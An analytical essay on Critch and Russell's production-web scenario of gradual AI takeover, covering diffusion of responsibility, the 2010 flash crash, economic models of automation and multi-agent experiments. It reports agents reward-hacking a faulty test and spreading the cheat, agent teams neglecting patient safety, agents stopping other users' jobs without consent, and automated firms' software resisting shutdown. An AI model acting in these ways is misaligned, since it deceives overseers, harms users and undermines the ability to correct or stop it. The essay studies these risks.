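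Critch had used the parts of this ending before. Version 1c of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* already included a call for a shutdown that governments could not carry out. A year earlier, Critch and Krueger had warned that people can't just turn off a malfunctioning system, as they can a simple machine, if it is so embedded in something like food distribution that switching it off would be politically untenable for any government, or if the system acts to prevent it. In the 2023 version, Critch and Russell move the question of a shutdown from the middle of the story to the end and leave it unanswered.

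The story can unfold slowly and still end abruptly, without the machines becoming any faster or more hostile. Early on, stopping the production web would disrupt little because few people depend on it, but it does so little damage that hardly anyone wants to stop it. Twenty years later the damage is obvious, but by then the web supplies most people's food and power. At each moment, a shutdown looks worse than one more year of harm, so people wait and become more dependent, which makes a shutdown more disruptive still. The delay ends when another year of waiting threatens to kill them. At that point no disruption is too great, and people who have tolerated the companies for decades have reason to attack them within weeks.

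Partial closures would not soften the change much, because a country that closed only its own automated factories would lose the goods they made while the web carried on elsewhere. Under the companies' new objective, their software could also resist closure for ordinary business reasons, without any wish to hurt people, since a closed company has no size, profit or market share.

The 2023 version is least convincing about who fights whom. It sets humanity against the companies, whereas in version 1c a shutdown would have meant war against both the companies and the people who depended on them for survival. Version 1c is more realistic, because people who got their food from the production web would have strong reasons to defend it, at least until the food stopped. A divided humanity might start fighting earlier, while the companies are weaker, or might never manage a shutdown.

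Other writers describe much the same process without any battle. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the term "irreversible entanglement" for a condition in which people can no longer separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse, and have lost the skills they would need to take charge again. It compares this to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense loss. In its account, people lose control through small decisions that each save some time or money, until they no longer manage the economy they live in. *The AI Risk Spectrum* ends its retelling at the point where automated systems run the electrical grids, water treatment and food distribution, and turning them off would cause immediate collapse. It allows for either a decisive failure (a "bang") or a gradual one (a "whimper") after that.

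Critch had not become more hopeful since 2021, so a more likely reason for the more open ending is the paper's subject, which is harm to societies, with extinction as the extreme case. Three weeks before he announced *TASRA*, he wrote in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) that humanity had about a 20% chance of surviving the next 50 years. He put the probability of extinction from interactions among many AI systems at about 50%, even if each system obeyed its creators and users, and from a single out-of-control system at 15% to 25%. He expected people to lose control of the global economy gradually and then die from some combination of pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict. For his most likely account of how this would happen, he linked to the 2021 post, although none of its slow production-web stories includes a war. So he already saw military conflict as part of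 the story when the paper appeared.

### The story in four steps

After the story, Critch and Russell restate it abstractly:

1. AI technology spread during a period when it was useful to the people who adopted it.
2. Control passed gradually from people to AI systems under two competitive pressures. Institutions gained speed (a) by automating their internal work, and (b) by preferring to make deals with other fully automated companies.
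3. People could not agree on when, or by how much, to slow the technology down or shut it off.
4. Once those pressures had produced a closed production web, its companies had no incentive, from either production or consumption, to protect human well-being, and they eventually became harmful.

The summary names no particular firms or professions, and it fits the 2021 versions 1a, 1b and 1c as well as it fits Story 1b. To that extent, it serves the same purpose as the missing RAAP concept. In 2021, Critch called the competitive pressures in the second step a control loop, and the summary divides them into two parts.

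The second part is the more useful addition because it explains why automated companies would cluster together. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a good example, in which an automated steel manufacturer needs iron ore. Its purchasing system requests prices from hundreds of suppliers. Most have human sales staff who need hours or days to check the inventory and consult their managers, but a few have software that replies at once with prices and delivery times. Delays cost money, so within months the manufacturer buys only from the automated suppliers. Even a supplier with excellent ore then has to automate its sales to get the business, though nobody has decided to build an economy without people.

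The third step is weaker because it describes a failure without explaining it. People have sometimes agreed to restrain a profitable industry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, and gives three conditions that helped it succeed: a clear scientific consensus, available substitutes, and economic arrangements for who would bear the costs. Critch and Russell's story would be stronger if it showed which of these was missing. Consensus would be hard to reach before the inflection point, while the evidence still favors the companies. Substitutes would be hard to find later, because the obvious ones are slower companies, which would already have gone bankrupt.

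The word "incentive" in the fourth step needs some care. Companies have two reasons to look after people, who are their workers and their customers, and a closed web removes both. The summary leaves out a third reason, which is that somebody presumably still owns the shares. Lacking an incentive to protect people is also different from having an incentive to harm them, and to get from the first to the second, Critch and Russell need something like the 2020 argument about the fragility of human bodies.

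### Algae, colonies, oil companies and ants

Critch and Russell also use several comparisons to make the story seem less strange, but each fits only part of the four-step summary.

Algal blooms illustrate the last step. When nutrients wash into a lake, algae can multiply so quickly that their decay uses up the oxygen in the water and the fish suffocate. The algae don't intend any harm, so the case supports the claim that growth alone can make a place unlivable for others. It doesn't support the earlier steps, because the fish didn't choose to let the algae in or come to rely on them for goods and services. Blooms also tend to end when the nutrients run out, while an industrial economy might keep growing for longer because it can switch to new materials and sources of energy.

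Colonies are a better match for the closed circle. A new colony needs supplies and trade from outside, which gives outsiders some influence over it. Once it can feed and arm itself, both the country that founded it and the people who already lived nearby have less to bargain with. But colonists are people with intentions, who often act together under leaders, so when a colony turns on its neighbors, someone is usually to blame. The production web belongs under diffusion of responsibility because it usually has no such person or group to blame.

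Of the four comparisons, the fossil fuel industry is the most relevant to the third step and the only one that involves modern companies. It sells a useful product that whole societies depend on, and they have struggled to cut back even after learning what it does to the climate. The "difficult collective decision" at the end of Story 1b is a harsher form of the decision to cut back on fossil fuels. But the industry still needs human workers and customers, so taxes, boycotts and substitutes can affect it. It's also debatable whether responsibility for its harms is diffuse. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, an essay from October 2024, Critch gives oil executives who take no action on global warming as an example of shortsightedness. Executives who know about a harm and carry on would come closer to willful indifference, which is a different type in the taxonomy.

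The most memorable comparison is to ants and acacias. Some Central American acacia trees house and feed ants, which guard them against weeds and hungry animals. In *Trees Trap Ants Into Sweet Servitude*, written for National Geographic, Yong (2013) reported the biologist Martin Heil's finding that the trees' nectar makes the ants dependent on it. Critch and Russell describe the ants as unable to digest other foods, which is slightly too broad. According to Atmos' *Symbiotic Ant-Plants and the Changing Math of Mutualism*, the nectar of one such tree, *Acacia cornigera*, contains no sucrose but does contain an enzyme that disrupts sucrose digestion in the ant's gut. The ants can therefore drink this nectar but not ordinary nectar. They also have other food, because the trees grow small bodies rich in protein and fat, which the ants feed to their larvae.

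In the comparison, people are the ants and the automated economy is the tree. It supports the idea that a partnership can benefit both sides and still take away one side's ability to leave. It also shows that this can happen without anyone plotting it, since the arrangement evolved over millions of years. The comparison breaks down because the tree needs its ants. *Host Plant Use by Competing Acacia-Ants*, a study of these trees in Mexico, describes the partnership as obligate, meaning that each partner depends on the other. A tree that starved its ants would lose its guards. A production web can, by definition, do without people, so it lacks this restraint.

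Some ant species mentioned in the same study live on the trees' food and shelter but do nothing to protect them. These parasites may be closer to humanity's position at the end of the story. Their survival shows that a species can live off a host that gains nothing from it, at least until the host evolves a defense or needs the resources for something else. That is slightly more encouraging than the fourth step, though few people would choose to rely on it.

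### Two texts, one concern

The shared wording alone would show that Story 1b is based on version 1a. The opening invention, the management assistants, the precision manufacturers and the doubtful board members all reappear, several in the same phrases. It's less clear whether Critch saw Story 1b as a restatement of 1a or as a new argument that reused an old illustration.

Critch's own remarks suggest, with some qualifications, that the 2023 version is a restatement. When he announced *TASRA* on 13 June 2023, he said that many of its ideas would not be new to forum readers, and he listed the production web among its highlights as an example of industries that could get out of control in a closed loop. But he didn't say which ideas were old. He also said that he and Russell wrote the paper partly in response to calls for more detailed accounts of how AI could go wrong, including a Twitter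 exchange between the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yoshua Bengio. That reason has little to do with the 2021 post, although reusing its story was one way to provide such an account.

The October 2024 essay connects the two texts more directly. Critch describes a gradual, multipolar route to extinction through the automation of industries, then says he wrote about it in broader terms with Russell in *TASRA* and also in the 2021 post. He reproduces the diagram of industries from that post. So by 2024, at least, he saw the two texts as accounts of one concern. But he was looking back sixteen months after the paper, in an essay about something else, and he doesn't describe how he saw the texts while writing them.

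The paper's reference list contains neither the 2021 post nor the 2020 report. Critch and Russell cite an Alignment Forum post by David Dalrymple and several of Critch's earlier papers, so they had no rule against citing forum posts. They may have thought that a story needs no citation, or may have wanted the paper to stand on its own for readers outside the forum. Someone who reads only *TASRA* won't learn that the story had already been through a long public argument over whether its companies were misaligned. *The AI Risk Spectrum* credits both the 2021 post and *TASRA*, and combines the failing human-run firms of the 2023 version with the countries competing for automated businesses in 1c and the companies that turn themselves into DAOs in 1d.

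All of these statements about the story's origin are Critch's, and Russell's view of the story is harder to establish. In the 2021 post, Critch reported conversations in which Russell said that a technological society has to learn human preferences through its aggregate behavior to stay beneficial to its members. That is close to the concern behind the production web. It shows that Russell was sympathetic to the general idea before their joint paper, but not whether he contributed to the 2023 changes, such as those to the companies' objective and the ending.

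## Diffusion of responsibility as a cause of harm

Critch and Russell word their definition of diffusion of responsibility, or Type 1, in three slightly different ways.

The first question in Critch and Russell's decision tree is whether a unified group is primarily accountable for *creating* the technology. The description beside it is broader, covering technology where no one is uniquely accountable for its "creation or use". In the main discussion, the phrase is "creation or deployment". The wording matters when one laboratory writes a program that ten thousand companies use, because the laboratory is accountable for creating it, but perhaps nobody is accountable for its use as a whole. Since a case's type depends on the answer to the tree's question, that question is the definition to start from.

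*TASRA* also suggests that the lack of a responsible party may help cause harm. Critch and Russell write that automated processes can harm society when no one is primarily responsible for them, and "perhaps even as a result of the absence of responsibility." If that is right, putting someone in charge should prevent some of the harm, and researchers have recently tried this with teams of AI agents.

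### Four neighboring ideas

Critch and Russell compare Type 1 to a tragedy of the commons. In the biologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay of that name, herders share a pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so everyone keeps adding animals until they ruin the pasture. The harm comes from the incentives, not from uncertainty about who did what, since anyone could count each herder's cattle. The production-web story ends in a tragedy of the commons, with land, water and oxygen as the shared resources, but a harm can have diffuse origins without any shared resource to use up.

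Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structural risk concerns whether changing one agent's behavior would change the danger, not who is accountable for it. One of their examples is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see structural causes behind what looked like a technical failure, but nothing in their account suggests that Uber was not accountable.

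A later post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, describes structure as a way of looking at risks, including accidents and misuse, and rejects a fixed list of structural risks. In practice, people can easily use the term to make a judgment about blame. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah wrote that "structural" sounded to him as if no specific person or organization had been in the wrong. That reading is close to Type 1 but fairly different from what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant.

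The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson still defended holding individual officials responsible for their own part. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed the problem among several barriers to accountability in computing, such as the habit of blaming the computer, and argued for removing them. The problem can arise inside a single ministry or company, which the 2023 tree treats as unified. So if one firm's product harmed a society and nobody could work out which of its 500 engineers was at fault, the case would not be Type 1.

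In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that requires only one maker and one machine. He argued that if a machine keeps learning in use, its makers and operators cannot in principle predict or control everything it does. It would then be unfair to hold them responsible, and there is nobody else to hold responsible. In the tree, such a machine would usually fall under Type 2 or Type 3, because an identifiable firm built it and misjudged its effects. A production web would also have this problem, since even its companies' boards can't tell what their software is optimizing for, but the story falls under Type 1 because of the number of companies involved.

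### Who could be replaced, and who answers

A process is robust and agent-agnostic, in Critch's 2021 sense, if it leads to the same outcome when other agents take over its parts. Type 1 concerns whether anyone is accountable for the outcome. Either condition can hold without the other.

The Uber crash is a plausible case of robustness with clear accountability. If Zwetsloot and Dafoe are right about the pressure, a different team of engineers might well have switched off the brake too, but one company could still be held accountable. Critch and Krueger's original example of uncoordinated development is the reverse case. In it, a powerful but incomplete system picks up an algorithm that another group happened to release. No single group is primarily responsible, but the disaster depends on two particular groups releasing their work at about the same time. If either had waited a year, nothing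 in the example would have pushed someone else to take its place.

Critch's flash-war stories are harder to classify. Deterrence by threat would work much the same way between other countries, so the process is robust. Each government is responsible for its own warning system, but no group created both. The war is Type 1 if the two systems count as a single technology, but probably not if either is considered alone.

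Classifying harms by accountability makes prediction harder, because an analyst who knows only that nobody is accountable can predict much less than one who has identified the pressure behind the process. The tree also puts each case in only one category. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch points out that a flash war could be both an accident and the result of a harmful process, and the tree can't record that overlap.

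Focusing on accountability is more practical because courts and regulators routinely decide who is accountable, whereas it is often impossible to establish whether a one-off event would have happened with different actors. A finding that nobody is accountable for a harm also gives legislators a gap in the law to fix.

However, fixing the diffusion of responsibility may not stop the harm. In Critch's agent-focused explanation from 2021, no agent was "primarily causally responsible", while in the 2023 taxonomy no group is "primarily accountable". These claims differ, because a hospital can be accountable for an overdose that a faulty pump caused. Similarly, a law could make a party accountable for a future production web, which would take the web out of Type 1 without slowing its factories.

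### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Critch and Russell's real-world example of Type 1 is the flash crash. In their account, trading algorithms from a variety of companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes, and people then stepped in and reversed the damage. Official sources support this account in general, but not in every detail.

The main figures come from Senate testimony by Schapiro (2010), who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. By 2:42 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down about 3.9% amid worry about Greece's finances and other matters. In the next five minutes it fell another 573.27 points, or 5.49%, bringing the total fall to about 9%. A 5.49% fall would erase $1 trillion only if the whole market had been worth about $18 trillion beforehand,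 whereas a 9% fall would do so in a market worth about $11 trillion. The fall in an index of 30 companies can't establish the total loss, but the trillion-dollar figure is safer for the day's whole decline than for those five minutes.

In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), then a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, wrote of the cause described in its joint report with the SEC that "there was no one culprit." Prices had been unsteady all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. One institution then used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion. The futures market went into shock, and arbitragers, who trade on price differences between markets, moved to other venues and spread the disruption within minutes.

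The fund manager Waddell & Reed defended its trading in a statement printed in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. It said its 75,000 contracts made up 1% of the day's volume and that it believed it was one of 250 firms active in that market during the sell-off. The true share was about 1.3% of the 5.7 million contracts traded, but a full day's volume is a poor basis for judging trades in a collapse that took minutes.

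*The Flash Crash*, an analysis of trading records from the same futures market, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. These traders, who buy and sell in large volume but hold little at any moment, traded as they had on the three previous days, 3 to 5 May. For a short time, investors wanted to sell far more than others wanted to buy, and other traders bought the excess only at a very low price. This fits Type 1 well, because no program had to malfunction. The case for a robust process is weaker, because similar high-frequency trading had produced no crash on the previous days. Such markets may be bound to crash eventually, but one afternoon of trading is not enough evidence to show it.

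In 2015, after Chilton's statement, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader based near London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. He was one contributor among many, so the crash still fits Type 1, but only because the tree's question is about who was *primarily* accountable.

People also reversed less of the damage than Critch and Russell imply. The SEC reported that the exchanges canceled trades in 286 securities, made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. The rule did not cover someone who had sold shares at half their earlier price.

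### Arrest predictions that come true

Critch and Russell's other story of diffuse responsibility is Story 1a, "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism". Scientists develop an algorithm that answers questions about a person from information that anyone can find or buy, such as social media posts and shopping records, and they make it freely available. Employers use it to ask whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. Courts and regulators try to ban the practice on privacy grounds but struggle because the information is public. Innocent people who resemble past offenders lose out on jobs, and more of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the algorithm too, and because unemployment predicts property crime, it directs them toward the unemployed. News of the arrests reaches social media, and the algorithm uses it to rate the same people as even riskier.

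An example with invented numbers shows how such a loop behaves. Suppose that without the algorithm police would arrest 2% of a certain group each year, and that every percentage point of predicted arrests adds half a point of real ones, through lost jobs and closer policing. If each year's prediction is the previous year's rate, arrests rise to 3%, then 3.5%, then 3.75%, and level off at 4%. The rate settles at 2% divided by (1 − *k*), where *k* is the strength of the feedback, here 0.5. At *k* = 0.9 it would reach 20%, and at 1 or above it would keep climbing until something else stopped it. An auditor who compared the algorithm's predictions with later arrests would eventually find it accurate, even though, at *k* = 0.5, the predictions had caused half of the arrests.

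The process is fairly robust, because one employer who gives up the tool barely changes a rejected applicant's prospects. Responsibility for using the tool is also diffuse, but responsibility for creating it may not be. If the scientists were a single team, the answer to the tree's first question is yes, and the story is no longer Type 1. It would then be Type 2 if they expected no great effect on society.

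Critch and Russell come close to acknowledging this. When they introduce Type 2, they write that both of their Type 1 stories already show how a technology's scope can grow once people copy it many times or modify it in ways its creators probably didn't intend. They then turn to cases where only one team is responsible, so they evidently didn't regard the scientists in Story 1a as primarily responsible for what followed. That judgment is reasonable, but it relies on the wording about use or deployment, not on the question in the tree.

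### One supplier for every company

The production web itself presents the same difficulty. Suppose that every firm in the web runs on one model from one supplier instead of products from competing technology companies. Slow firms still fail, automated firms still prefer to deal with one another, and the land and water still run out. But a unified group has now created the AI, so the story may no longer be Type 1. It would become Type 2, 3 or 4, depending on whether the supplier foresaw a large effect and a serious danger.

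The story can stay in Type 1 under either of two readings. One treats the whole web of factories, robots and contracts as the technology, which still has many creators. The other considers how the model is used, since no firm is uniquely accountable for how all the others use it. Both readings are defensible, but the decision tree doesn't settle which is right. The answer to its first question depends partly on how concentrated the AI industry is, so two futures with the same competition and the same deaths can get different answers.

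The change of type is not entirely arbitrary, though, because a single supplier creates a new way to intervene. It could change every company's conduct at once by altering its model. If firms could switch to a less cautious supplier, competition would continue as before, and the original supplier would be as replaceable as any other participant. If they couldn't switch, the supplier's decision alone might stop the process, which would then not be very robust. Asking about accountability therefore reveals a possible point of intervention that a description of competition among firms could miss.

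A shared model also adds a danger that the original story lacks. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes how one unusual case or malicious instruction can make every agent built on the same model fail together. Each reaches the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, so to a human overseer they look like independent checks that agree. In a production web, the companies' software might miss the same warning sign in every industry, and a second opinion from another company's system would do less to resolve the board members' doubts.

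### When nobody on the team checks

Psychologists have long suggested that missing responsibility can itself cause harm. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané studied bystanders in emergencies and used the phrase "diffusion of responsibility" to describe how each person is less likely to help when others are present. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect among AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools.

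In the main experiments, the same job went either to one agent or to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model from Anthropic. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore could not fully meet both goals.

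Teams sacrificed safety more than single agents did. Teams using Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Capability alone apparently doesn't predict how much a team will neglect safety.

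Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole sepsis program, identified harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Controlling for these behaviors shrank the single agents' average advantage from 24 percentage points to about 4, as one would expect if safety suffered because each agent kept to its own part. The evidence has two weaknesses. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote support for its judgments. In the recommender task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

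A change in the team's organization is better evidence about cause, because the researchers imposed it. When the manager named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, the sepsis team's score rose by about 26 points on average, roughly to the level of a single agent. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap between the team and a single agent, and neither did most forms of review. How much the lead helped varied across models, and adding a written safety specification made the benefit more reliable. Still, these results support Critch and Russell's suggestion that a lack of responsibility can cause harm, at least in a team of nine.

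Srinivasan and colleagues measured whether agents that would prevent a harm when acting alone fail to do so in a team. They contrast this with Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao's formal, blame-based notion, which concerns outcomes that several agents could each have prevented. The taxonomy's decision tree instead classifies harm by whether the AI had a unified creator. Anthropic trained every agent in these teams, so they had a unified creator even though responsibility became diffuse. The experiment is therefore a small, real version of the single-supplier case, and it doesn't show that such harm is Type 1.

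### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a harm that spreads by example. Across 17 experiments, he gave 20,111 agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could fail the test or report it, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

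Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that could read a record of each other's work, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced the copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

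The cheating looks more like a self-sustaining process than diffusion of responsibility. Each cheat has an identifiable author, and whoever decided to accept any work that passed the visible tests can be held responsible for that decision. But the cheating spreads from one agent to the next, somewhat as automation spreads through the production web once its benefits are visible.

However, the process depended on which model the agents used, so it was not agent-agnostic. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Replacing the agents with that model would have stopped the spread, whereas Critch thought this kind of remedy might fail against the processes he described. Vaid ran 14 of the 17 experiments on a single OpenAI model and planted the first cheat in most of them. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem,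 so the spread also depended heavily on the task.

### One agent each, or one for everybody

The companies in a production web serve different owners, whereas the agents in the other two sets of experiments worked for the same side. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) is closer to the story in this respect. It compared one agent that served a whole group of users with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message one another. The comparison covered 77 scenarios where the users' requests competed for something scarce. The table gives results for three of the four settings, with Claude Opus 5 first in each pair and Claude Sonnet 5 second.

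| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for all users | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |

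The computing budget results most closely resemble the bystander studies. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%, although the larger teams also faced different scenarios. GPT and Qwen agents erred in the opposite direction, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a good result for the group can come from conduct that an individual user would object to.

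In the clinic, when the facts arrived in several calls and Opus 5 teams failed to book an urgent patient, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases, so missing information was often not the problem. In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, an agent often completed the order before a message about another user's request had reached it. Poor group results can therefore look like diffusion of responsibility when the cause is a late message. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 45.5% for a plain rerun. Letting only a designated lead check out worked no better than a rerun.

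Critch and Russell warned that separate AI systems, or teams of people and AI, could end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each undoes the others' work. They discuss this under Type 3, harm that is worse than expected, rather than Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. So in their taxonomy, having many users and systems doesn't by itself make responsibility diffuse.

### From small teams to industries

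These experiments best support the narrow claim that agents that behave well alone can fail to address a harm when in a group, even when nobody is competing to survive. If software ran most companies, this could add to the delay in Story 1b, where boards and governments notice trouble but don't manage to act on it.

They provide much less evidence about why a production web would form, because no agent in them went out of business for being slow, and none could build up a circle of equally fast trading partners. Real industries also have contracts, insurers and courts that assign responsibility in advance, so the problem may be less severe there than in small teams without such institutions. It may also be worse in one respect, because an industry has no project manager who can appoint a safety lead with one instruction, as a researcher can. Paliskara and colleagues caution that systems that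 arise on their own may have nobody in that position.

A closer test would let simulated companies buy from one another, lose customers and go bankrupt, and would replace the model behind some of them halfway through. If the surviving companies still came to trade mainly with one another, the process would be robust in Critch's sense, regardless of who was accountable for the models.

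## Whether the story depends on misaligned systems

Readers of the 2021 post argued about whether the production-web story depends on misaligned AI systems. Several thought it could end in extinction only if the systems were badly misaligned with the people they served, while Critch thought reasonably well-aligned systems could bring it about too. Replacing a production-web company's software would matter a great deal if the old software had been failing the company's owners, but much less if competition pushed any replacement in the same direction. If Critch's critics are right, solving alignment for one user and one system would mostly solve the production web as well.

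Critch never set his argument out formally, but the stories and his replies to comments come to roughly this:

1. Competition makes firms automate and remove human checks on their software.
2. Each AI system is aligned with the people it serves well enough that they keep it running.
3. Boards and governments fail to agree to slow down.
4. Once the companies can supply one another, they have no reason to preserve people.

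The main critics in the comments were the alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano, and Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term effects of AI.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through small steps, without any AI system seizing power. They cite *TASRA* in their opening sentence, and one of them, Krueger, wrote the 2020 report with Critch. They treat alignment as a matter of degree, as Critch does, but they also apply the word to institutions, so that an economy is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. On their account, modern economies have done this fairly well because they needed people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labor.

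### Competition and human checks

The reviewer who praised the 2021 post also thought Critch's firms were too efficient, since large companies can put off savings for years. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, the economists Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model the pressure to automate in more detail. Each of *N* identical firms in a sector decides what share of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI, but costs the sector *ℓ* in sales because displaced workers spend less. The firm that automates loses only *ℓ*/*N* of those sales, and its rivals lose the rest. Each firm therefore automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, where *k* measures how quickly further tasks become harder to automate, but every firm would earn more if they all stopped at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

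In one of their examples, AI costs 30% of a wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half of their income in the sector. Then *s* is 0.7 of a wage and *ℓ* is 0.35. With a very large number of firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for them jointly. With five firms, each automates 1.8 times as much, and a monopolist doesn't over-automate at all. Foresight doesn't prevent this, because automating more is each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do. The reviewer's objection corresponds to a high *k* in this model. Sluggish firms automate less and exceed the joint optimum by a smaller amount, but they still exceed it.

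The model fits the early part of the production-web story better than the later part. Its firms lose sales when they automate because their workers are also their customers. As companies come to sell mainly to one another, *ℓ* shrinks toward zero, and both formulas give *s*/*k*. The firms then automate even more, and none is worse off for it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on automation equal to the lost sales that fall on other firms. In a closed production web that tax would be close to zero, unless a government set it to protect people rather than sales.

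Slow firms might also give less warning than the reviewer hoped. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models two ways displacement can happen. Mixed firms may reduce their human share continuously as AI improves. But in an industry that has already split into human-only and machine-only firms, a small improvement in AI can put all the human-only firms out of business at once. The idealistic holdouts in Story 1b are in that position, so they could do reasonably well until shortly before they all closed.

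Kulveit and colleagues add two pressures that Critch's stories leave out. Employers pay payroll taxes on human workers and must meet minimum-wage and safety rules for them, while AI has few equivalent costs. People also stop training for work they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines harder to do without.

All of this concerns the loss of jobs more than the loss of checks. A firm could replace every worker and still have its owners review what the software does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) deals with the checks directly. It argues that deploying unverified AI work becomes rational for each firm, because the firm keeps the gains while outsiders bear much of the risk of catastrophe. Using one AI system to verify another gives false confidence if both miss the same errors. The paper also describes an incentive to verify, since customers may pay more to firms that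 can accept liability when something goes wrong.

### The automated chief executive

Kosoy thought the stories described ordinary alignment failures, because the management assistants and DAOs don't pursue the goals of their users and owners. Christiano agreed, and asked why any company would aim to maximize production if its software served the shareholders. An aligned company would also automate fully, join the same trading network and produce about as efficiently as the others, but its proceeds would go to shareholders or wherever they directed. If food and oxygen ran short, the shareholders would want them, and the company would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories.

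Critch replied with the example of an automated chief executive. At first the software meets the board regularly, and the board's corrections keep its decisions close to what the board wants. The board then decides that these meetings slow the company down and tells the software to hold fewer. The software may warn that its decisions will suit the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none can safely stop first. The software follows its instructions throughout, yet the company drifts from what anyone wanted.

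This shows convincingly how a board could knowingly accept worse alignment, but it explains less convincingly how the board members end up dead. A human executive whose board no longer wanted to hear about routine purchases would still mention that the company was using up the region's drinking water. Christiano similarly considered it a textbook case of misalignment when software keeps its owner content from day to day while moving further and further from what the owner really wants. He would expect this if researchers made no progress at all and companies deployed the systems anyway.

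Another commenter suggested that the two men might be imagining check-ins of very different difficulty. If a small team could correct the software in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned. If correcting it took a large part of the effort that went into training it, the misalignment was serious. This is a good test, but the stories contain too little detail to apply it.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* credits a 2020 AI Impacts piece as a forerunner and describes it as a story of aligned systems that people use shortsightedly. In it, a man called Bob gets a great business and the AI's values shape the future. But the piece also supports Critch's critics, because according to the passage he quotes, this outcome required both that Bob misuse the AI and that the AI be misaligned.

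Another commenter supported Critch by questioning whether companies serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where some shareholders live, or by ruining a competitor whose shares they also own. Software that maximized the share price as instructed could therefore harm every shareholder. This helps explain how a board might unintentionally install a harmful objective. It only partly supports the claim that the systems are aligned, because the software follows an instruction that serves its owners badly.

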